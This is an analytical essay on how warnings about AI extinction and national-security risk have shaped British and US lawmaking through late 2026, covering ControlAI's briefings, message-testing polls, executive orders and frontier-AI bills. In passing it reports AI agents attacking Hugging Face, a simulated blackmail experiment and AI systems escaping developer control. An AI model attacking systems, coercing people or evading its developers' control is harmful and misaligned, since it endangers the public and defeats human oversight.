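ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has tried speaking candidly on a larger scale. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that the team had no contacts in Parliament, so it wrote to politicians it did not know, followed up persistently and offered 45-minute briefings. Most knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot, and they welcomed the chance to ask basic questions.

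The briefers then asked each politician to support a short public statement, which is a firmer sign of agreement than a friendly meeting. The statement notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says that specialised AI benefits science and medicine, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on Britain to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

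When ControlAI first showed the statement to staffers and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, and lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, report what happened instead:

| Date | Meetings held | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Briefings of more than 70 lawmakers | About 1 in 3 of those briefed |
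| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings | More than 100 |
| May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 |

Parliamentarians attended 126 of the 140 introductory briefings, and only staff attended the other 14. Of the 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had therefore won over about 46 MPs, or 7 per cent of the House of Commons.

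The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to recruit. Once the campaign had 40 to 50, they began introducing colleagues, and recruitment became easier. This fits Soares's claim that the stigma weakens as more people speak openly. But García Martínez also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. These could have made later recruits more receptive regardless of what the briefers said.

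lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The closest match is Zero Hour, which gained the support of 246 parliamentarians for a climate and nature bill in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI gained 125 in 16 months, a rate of 94 a year. Those 16 months start in December 2024, however, while García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would lower the rate to 75. ControlAI also had more staff working on Parliament, though its cause was far less familiar. lgonza and a co-writer belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

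These results refute the prediction that no politician would sign. They don't show that mentioning extinction helped, because ControlAI did not offer a comparable group of politicians a version without the word. The politicians who agreed to a briefing were probably more interested in AI than those who ignored the invitation. Supporters can also accept that eminent people have warned of extinction, and that superintelligence would threaten national security, without expecting extinction themselves.

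ControlAI uses both frames. Andrea writes that its staff brief lawmakers "without mincing words", but its political requests rely heavily on security arguments. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was leading ControlAI's push for that recognition. ControlAI also drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities. The definition doesn't mention extinction. Advocates can therefore talk about extinction with lawmakers and still draft laws in terms that security officials would recognise.

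Support from individual legislators has not changed the government's position. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, and that the government said a ban was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says that bills from individual MPs rarely become law and expects this one to make little further progress. According to official records, ministers also had at least 530 meetings with the AI industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, but about one with ControlAI, which mostly approached backbenchers.

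### The case against

Other critics worry about what people will do if they believe the warnings. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), an essay in the magazine Palladium, argues that such warnings have repeatedly sped up the technology they were meant to slow. By telling people that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful, the "doomers" inspired some of them to try to build it. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event run by Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later.

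Landau-Taylor expects the same thing to happen with governments. He thinks that if officials in Washington come to believe AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to companies, they will develop it for military use, as they have with other powerful technologies.

The history is suggestive, but nobody knows whether other investors and researchers would have built similar companies a little later without the warnings. The forecast about governments also counts at least as strongly against the security argument. A defence ministry that learns AI can break into well-protected networks has an obvious reason to want such a system. It would have less reason to build superintelligence if it believed that doing so would kill the owners along with everyone else.

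Landau-Taylor also doubts that the stronger remedies that candid advocates favour would work. A pause would give society more time to prepare, but he thinks American institutions are becoming less competent, so they might handle superintelligence worse in ten years than they would now. This is a reasonable objection to assuming that delay always helps, but he gives little weight to the safety research people could do in the meantime.

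In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026), who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that apocalyptic rhetoric poses a more immediate danger, because people who think the end is near become more willing to take risks and support extreme measures. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The suspect had earlier told podcast journalists that AI would probably end the human race, and Abrams reports that he wrote a manifesto listing AI leaders to kill. Abrams also discusses the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it.

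These cases make the danger credible, but they can't show how much public warnings contribute to it. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. Very few of those people attack anyone, so apocalyptic belief alone is a poor predictor of violence. Some attackers might also have found another cause if they had never heard of AI risk.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among those who blamed "doomers" for the attack on Altman's home. OpenAI has an obvious interest in discrediting people who want to restrict it, but that doesn't make the concern baseless. Abrams still wants AI companies to be open about the risks and to describe them factually. Advocates can talk about extinction and still do much of what Abrams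 asks by admitting uncertainty, proposing lawful remedies and condemning violence.

Listeners may also discount a claim they cannot check. García Martínez found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" invites the question "How so?", and a campaigner without scientific standing then has to prove the case. Many listeners have also seen AI do little that impressed them. One parliamentary staffer told her team that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

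García Martínez gets around this by starting with the 2023 extinction statement and showing politicians the list of signatories. Some politicians suspect the company heads of exaggerating to attract investors. She responds that Hinton and Bengio signed too, and that several employees risked losing valuable shares to speak out. After that, she explains how developers train AI and why they cannot fully predict what it will do.

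The list of names is good evidence that it isn't only cranks who fear extinction, but weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because experts disagree. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Soares suggests asking sceptics what they know that the Nobel laureates don't, but a sceptic could ask him the same question about the experts on the other side. Both would do better to argue about evidence that people can examine, such as METR's account of the Hugging Face attack.

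### What the public responds to

Most voters will hear only a sentence or two, whereas the politicians who met ControlAI listened for 45 minutes and could ask questions. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which short messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

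The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. A simple way to score a message is:

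score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the 1,063 participants. Suppose participants chose a message as the most compelling 700 times and as the least compelling 1,050 times. Its score would be (700 − 1,050) / 3,500, or −0.1.

Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. In the paper's detailed findings, existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's summary overstates this result by saying that it came last in every group.

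The method measures which messages people prefer, and a message can score badly while still having some effect. Each question has one winner and one loser, so the scores average about zero even if all 18 messages are persuasive, and some theme has to come last. With only three messages per theme, the wording of one can also change the theme's score a great deal. An odd message about an AI therapist lowered the score of the mental health theme, which would otherwise have averaged about zero. Participants also only predicted what would move them to act, and the researchers did not check whether anyone signed a petition.

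Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to build a mass movement around extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes overwhelming, and find it hard to connect with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. They believe the extinction risk is real, so they had no reason to want that theme to fail. However, two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists that promotes campaigns about everyday harms.

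Seismic had already surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Some 60 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports Seismic's conclusion that existential risk ranks lowest among the public's worries about AI, but gives no percentages.

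Despite that ranking, Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 per cent of people in various polls, including Seismic's, say they are concerned about losing control of AI. About the same proportion say so about jobs and relationships. But people can easily tell a pollster they are concerned about something without considering it a priority. When Seismic asked about important problems in general, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

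The same caution applies to polls about regulation. In a British survey that ControlAI commissioned from YouGov, 87 per cent wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before releasing them, and 79 per cent wanted a national AI regulator. Such figures can reassure a politician that a safety law would not be unpopular, but they do not show that anyone would change their vote over it. An elected official with limited time will usually deal first with the problems that voters raise themselves.

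Trippenbach and colleagues therefore recommend that advocates start with jobs and children. They hope that anger over harms such as a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide would lead to independent audits, safety tests and liability laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that a legislature might stop at age limits for chatbots. Soares would see that outcome as confirmation that indirect campaigns win weak remedies. But a campaign for a ban on superintelligence may achieve nothing if it fails to interest voters.

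The test is only weak evidence about the security frame. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, which suggests that security language may reach conservatives whom other warnings do not. But a message about such weapons is different from one about hacked companies or competition with China. A better test would randomly assign Republicans, Democrats and independents to read a security warning, an extinction warning or nothing, then compare their support for a particular law. Hoes and Gilardi used a similar design to study whether talk of doom distracts from present harms, and Trippenbach and colleagues call for more controlled studies of how people react to different framings.

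Attention is easier to win than political support. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, but a single paid collaboration with a popular creator brought 1.6 million. Yet a widely watched warning may not persuade its viewers, or even its presenter. Hank Green, whose science channel made another of the sponsored videos, said afterwards that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe that AI would kill everyone.

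Chasing attention can also damage the candour that Soares defends. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, published one about Anthropic's blackmail experiment, and it flopped. After he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, the video reached 10 million views. The experiment took place in a simulated company, and nobody died. Saying plainly that AI might kill everyone is honest if the speaker believes it, but a title that makes a simulation sound like a real killing misleads viewers and gives opponents a fair reason to complain of scaremongering.

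### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, a warning that Jacob Coxon gave when he resigned from Anthropic spread widely. He said that those developing superintelligence thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, who quotes Coxon in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, claims that the warning woke up lawmakers around the world. By the middle of the month, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, and the 70 British parliamentarians had written to Burnham.

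Coxon's bluntness may have helped, but the timing makes it impossible to isolate its effect. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, so politicians already had a real incident to worry about. Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September, but he had been working with ControlAI since at least March, when he proposed powers to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Members of OpenAI's safety teams had resigned in earlier years after losing trust in the company, without starting a comparable debate.

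Coxon's background also mattered. He had worked at a leading laboratory and gave up his job there, which made it hard to accuse him of inventing the danger to promote his employer. A campaigner who used the same words would not have had that advantage, so other advocates can infer little from Coxon's success about how their own audiences would react.

Coxon's sentence was also easier to check than most extinction warnings because it described what his colleagues believed. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, promptly confirmed that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as quoted by Mondaq. This is good evidence that some people who build AI fear it, but much weaker evidence that they are right, and "could" may mean almost any probability.

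News coverage and social media shares also don't show how many people the warning persuaded, because they reflect everyone who saw it, including those who thought it ridiculous. Some of the most powerful people who heard the September warnings rejected them. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, and the British government turned down the ban.

The Labour MP Darren Jones's reaction may be more useful to advocates. In an open letter, he urged the United Nations to intervene in the unsafe development of superintelligence and argued that governments must step in whether or not the warnings were genuine. Governments need to deal with the danger if the warnings are genuine, and if they are not, governments have good reason to find out why companies are frightening the public about their own products.

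## What has the security framing achieved in Washington?

By early December 2026, warnings about AI and national security had helped win a great deal of attention in Washington and some voluntary commitments, but no federal law binding frontier model developers. The clearest success is an executive order that followed the announcement of Mythos, though it covers only hacking and is voluntary for companies. Much of what happened later in the year was due to other pressures, especially the summer's incidents, warnings from inside the AI companies and public anger over data centres.

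### Before Mythos

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) published a framework for reducing extreme risks from AI. They named biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, all forms of misuse, and left issues such as jobs and disinformation to others. The framework covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and would have required a license from a federal body before their release.

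The senators proposed a strong remedy based on a narrow security argument, as Gladstone had done a month earlier. They turned the framework into a bill in December 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and Romney retired. A separate working group formed by Chuck Schumer had recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, later complained of "a perception that we haven't done anything".

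The Trump administration kept the security testing and dropped the idea of licences. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that the most powerful models might soon create new national security risks through cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It assigned CAISI to test for these risks in partnership with the developers. Most of the plan was about speed, and its introduction, in a copy posted by Chiang, says the AI race is "America's to win". David Sacks, one of the three officials who signed that introduction, declared the "doomer narratives" wrong a month later, so he evidently did not count tests for weapons risks as doomerism.

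In December 2025 the White House used national security as a reason for less regulation. Trump signed an order calling for a national framework to override state AI laws that "stifle innovation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the order as a way to ensure the country's security and prosperity.

### The order that followed Mythos

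Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and the administration changed course within two months. In May several large companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. On 13 May, thirty-five members of Congress wrote a letter in response to Mythos.

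Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, but he rejected the draft a few hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from a Washington lobbying firm, says he reportedly rejected it after Sacks raised concerns. He signed the final version in private on 2 June. It allowed the government 30 days to examine a new model, down from the original 90, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

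The order gave the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. The agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian ones. The NSA's director then consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*.

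The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. This resembles the argument made after Mythos that a few weeks' head start would let software companies find and fix flaws in their own products. The order rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing or approval.

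Officials described all this as cyber defence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The order itself, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins with praise for the country's refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

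Strong evidence suggests that a security warning caused this order. The administration had revoked Biden's AI order on its first day in office and had resisted most proposals that might slow the industry. *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, an analysis by the law firm Lewis Brisbois, names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst for the change. The order's contents also fit that explanation, because it measures the one capability that had made Mythos famous and gives the main decision to an intelligence agency.

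But the order deals with little beyond that capability. The classified measurements do not cover biology, although the Action Plan had named biological weapons a year earlier. Sanger and Volz point out that open models are exempt from the review, even though terrorists could adapt them. The review also begins when a company is ready to share a model with outside partners, which would probably have been too late for the attack on Hugging Face that July. The model mainly responsible for that attack had not been released by OpenAI.

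Michael Garcia, who left a senior policy job at CISA in June, gave Sanger and Volz one explanation for such caution. He said that technology executives call the president when they dislike a possible policy, that the policy is then changed or dropped, and that officials fear getting ahead of him. Even a good security argument achieves little if the officials it persuades are afraid to act on it.

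### September 2026

Mythos had less effect on Congress than on the White House. Lawmakers and aides from both parties told Sanger and Volz that, until the second week of September, many members saw AI mainly as a dispute over data centres. Then Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and other current and former employees of the leading laboratories spoke up.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He forecast what a swarm of agents might do to the internet and proposed three steps: AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, they would coordinate how fast they advanced, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Mint's *Barack Obama urges Democrats to develop a clear public AI safety plan* reports that Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI the same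 kind of access as employees. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman postponed OpenAI's public offering until 2027, citing safety.

Sacks thought the companies were asking for permission to form a cartel, since competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. The Los Angeles Times quotes him telling them to stop pretending that the law "has to be suspended". His objection applies to Amodei's second step but not to the first, which a company can take alone. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax.

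Several leading Democrats took the opposite side. At a fundraiser on 10 September, Obama told the party to prepare a public plan for AI, and the next day Hillary Clinton called for a commission that would work at "warp speed" and an effort to enlist China. The Los Angeles Times summarised their message as an appeal to treat AI as an acute national security crisis, but neither uses that phrase in the remarks it quotes. In a written statement four days later, Obama warned of "potential catastrophe" and said voluntary standards would not be enough, according to Bloomberg's *Obama calls for AI safety measures, rebuking Trump approach*. He listed safety alongside jobs, children and a fair distribution of AI's benefits, a much broader case than the one Ball and Buchanan had made in May.

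Republicans in Congress were divided. Senator Thom Tillis, who is retiring, rejected the president's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to design its own rules first, some of which Congress could later turn into law. Speaker Johnson opposed a moratorium, said the companies could "self-police" and thought fears of extinction were overstated. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay.

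In the most promising negotiations, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, to revise a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in 2023. Cruz named biological and nuclear threats, which put the talks within the security framing. Drafts would have made companies legally responsible for reducing the harms of their models, according to a Politico report cited in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

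On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the election as almost gone. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September, and that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election.

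Agreement on the danger did not settle who should make the rules. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks. She opposed light regulation and would not accept a weak federal standard that overrode stronger state laws. The dispute over state laws is about how to divide power between Washington and the states, so a better description of the threat cannot resolve it.

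### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day those talks stalled, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it leaves room for later regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

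The accord resembles what Johnson had suggested two weeks earlier. Like Amodei's first step, it also brings in outsiders to check a company's work. But Amodei had asked for a slower pace, and an audit does not slow anything unless somebody acts on its findings.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton has no background in the technology industry, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and handled terrorism and espionage cases as a federal prosecutor in New York. The task force's report is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. It must weigh the dangers of AI against its benefits,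 review existing laws and propose a federal response to threats such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

On paper, this was a success for people who had spent years trying to interest security officials in AI. The country's most senior intelligence official now ran AI policy, and he had said on television that "super intelligence is a national security issue". In the same interview he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, arguing that other countries would carry on without the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He also thought existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with the harms. Under its charter, the task force must prevent overregulation as well as address threats.

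Clayton argued that "the risk of not being first is high", because an adversary who got there first would increase every other danger. Ball and Buchanan had also started from the premise that AI is a matter of national security, but concluded that audits should be mandatory. So advocates can persuade officials to treat AI as a security issue without getting the policies they want.

### What the bills would cover

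Members of Congress and outside groups wrote many proposals in 2026, and they disagree about which dangers the government should be able to act on.

The Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the broadest of the bipartisan bills. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. Dean Ball had proposed a similar role for private bodies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work on a model that created an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties. The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which lost it the support of some safety advocates.

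Sources disagree about when Obernolte introduced the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says June, whereas WLRN says July and cites an official entry dated 23 July, which makes July more likely for the formal introduction. The date matters because on 21 July OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face. A bill from June could not have been a response to that attack, and a long bill introduced two days after the admission was probably mostly written beforehand.

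The same goes for the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran also introduced on 23 July. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents and require developers to keep the technical ability to carry one out. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act is more clearly a reaction to the attack, because they cited it when they announced the bill in September. Their bill would have federal standards-setters work out how organisations can keep track of AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do.

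Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had been promoting a testing programme at the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, since 2025. Their bill explicitly covers loss of control. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the senators asked for a vote in September 2026, writing that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to computer networks. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this work informally and he wanted to ensure it continued.

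Anthropic privately gave members of Congress its own draft, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. In the policy framework behind the draft, the rules apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if two conditions were met:

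- There is a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

The thresholds are low compared with most definitions of catastrophe. The IST survey covered events that kill more than 10 million people, whereas a single large terrorist attack could injure 50. Baker Botts notes that the incidents the leading laboratories have disclosed caused neither widespread deaths nor damage above $1 billion. But the test covers future harm, so a harmless escape could still count as evidence of a larger danger. Much would depend on how likely harm must be for a judge to call it foreseeable,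 and Baker Botts gives no figure. Experts already disagree about how much damage a swarm of agents could do, and a judge would have to choose between them.

Anthropic stands to gain from some of the draft's provisions, since the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and would leave only one department able to stop a model. But unlike the accord, the draft would impose compulsory duties on Anthropic.

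Some advocates wanted much more. On 16 September twenty organisations sent Senate leaders a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asking for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wrote that advanced AI creates "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and mentioned national security only once, so they were able to form a broad coalition without leaving out extinction.

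Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency can protect the public. Like the British bill that ControlAI drafted, it defines its terms in the language of security. Their summary of the bill lists, as one test of superintelligence, whether a system could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government.

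| Text | Dangers covered | Strongest federal power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four senators' framework (2024) | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | License the largest models | Expired as a bill |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Test models by agreement | Government policy |
| June 2026 order | Hacking | See models early by agreement | In force |
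| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Adverse incidents, including loss of control | Test advanced AI | Not passed |
| Frontier Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspend or restrict a model | Under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain catastrophic incidents | Order a shutdown | Not passed |
| Anthropic's draft | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control | Ask a judge to halt a model | Private draft |
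| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence | Ban it | Not passed |

Loss of control is absent from the first three texts and prominent in the later ones. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill shows that some senators took it seriously before the summer of 2026, but the incidents made it much easier to include. Every text in the table that includes a power to stop a model is still a proposal.

The sponsors also disagree about whether security agencies should be in charge. Trahan said her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Lieu and Moran chose the Department of Homeland Security, and the June order relies on the NSA. The security framing has therefore influenced the dangers legislators list more consistently than their choice of agency.

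### The midterm elections

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Schumer's office promised comprehensive legislation in the new Congress on the risks AI poses to "our national security, workers, and consumers".

AI was an issue in the 2026 midterms. In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters said it was crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called it a major factor. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that groups favouring faster AI development spent heavily but achieved little.

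But the poll did not measure fear of a catastrophe. Lau and colleagues say the question concerned "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe the same figures as being about data centres alone and add that 76 per cent of voters would oppose a new one in their own community. People object to data centres because of electricity prices, tax breaks and the effects on the surrounding area, none of which has much to do with hacking or viruses.

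Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won long-held Republican governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas lost even though he had announced a halt to new permits. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the groups behind the letter to the Senate, said data centres stood for rising energy prices and voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. Although he has an interest in connecting the result to his own cause, he did not mention weapons or rogue agents.

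Data centres did not decide the election by themselves. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that they mattered to more than half of voters but were not the most important issue. CBS News' broader account of the election (2026) attributes the Democratic victory mainly to the economy and to disapproval of Trump, including his tariffs and his military action against Iran. An exit poll that covers one issue at a time cannot show how many people would have voted differently without that issue. Most voters who called AI a major factor may have had several other reasons to vote for the same candidate.

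The election did bring people with strong views on AI safety into Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat in California and proposes independently verified safety standards with fines for violations. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants to ban both superintelligence and the use of AI to design more capable AI.

### The position in December

A month after the election, Associated Press found no clear agreement on which ideas could make it into a final law. Legislators were considering federal safety standards, continuous independent testing, compulsory incident reports and kill switches, but had not decided whether a federal law should override state ones. Hickenlooper's proposal for a Senate select committee on AI had not won clear support from the incoming committee chairs. According to WFTV, Ron Wyden wanted to see the details and Sanders did not immediately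 endorse it. Lau and colleagues report that some future House committee leaders opposed a similar panel because it would take work away from them.

The Democrats' new majorities are also too small to pass most bills without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house. If every member voted, that would be 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on "catastrophic risk", which suggests that a narrow bill about weapons and AI escapes has a better chance than a broad one.

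Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act to override only weaker state laws and to add rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Politico reporting that Lau and colleagues cite. The new version may win back Democrats and safety groups, but it could lose the Republicans whose votes any law would need while Trump is president.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats might do better by matching their proposals to a legislative framework that the White House issued in March 2026. According to the Associated Press, the framework covers child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI, none of which is a catastrophic risk. Democrats could therefore follow his advice and pass an AI law that addresses none of the risks in the security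 argument.

The security issue with the most momentum in December was the sale of chips to China. In late October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a woman close to Huang to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for a data centre company accused of helping to get restricted chips to China. Huang lost his job at Nvidia and regained it 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board. By May, according to records released during the scandal, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had been shipped.

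Congress and the administration responded faster than they had to any previous AI incident. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and a week later it placed export restrictions on seven Asian companies. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip controls to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department's measures are compulsory, unlike the accord or the June order's review. But they restrict what a foreign rival can buy or rent, not what American developers can build or release.

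### Did the framing cause any of this?

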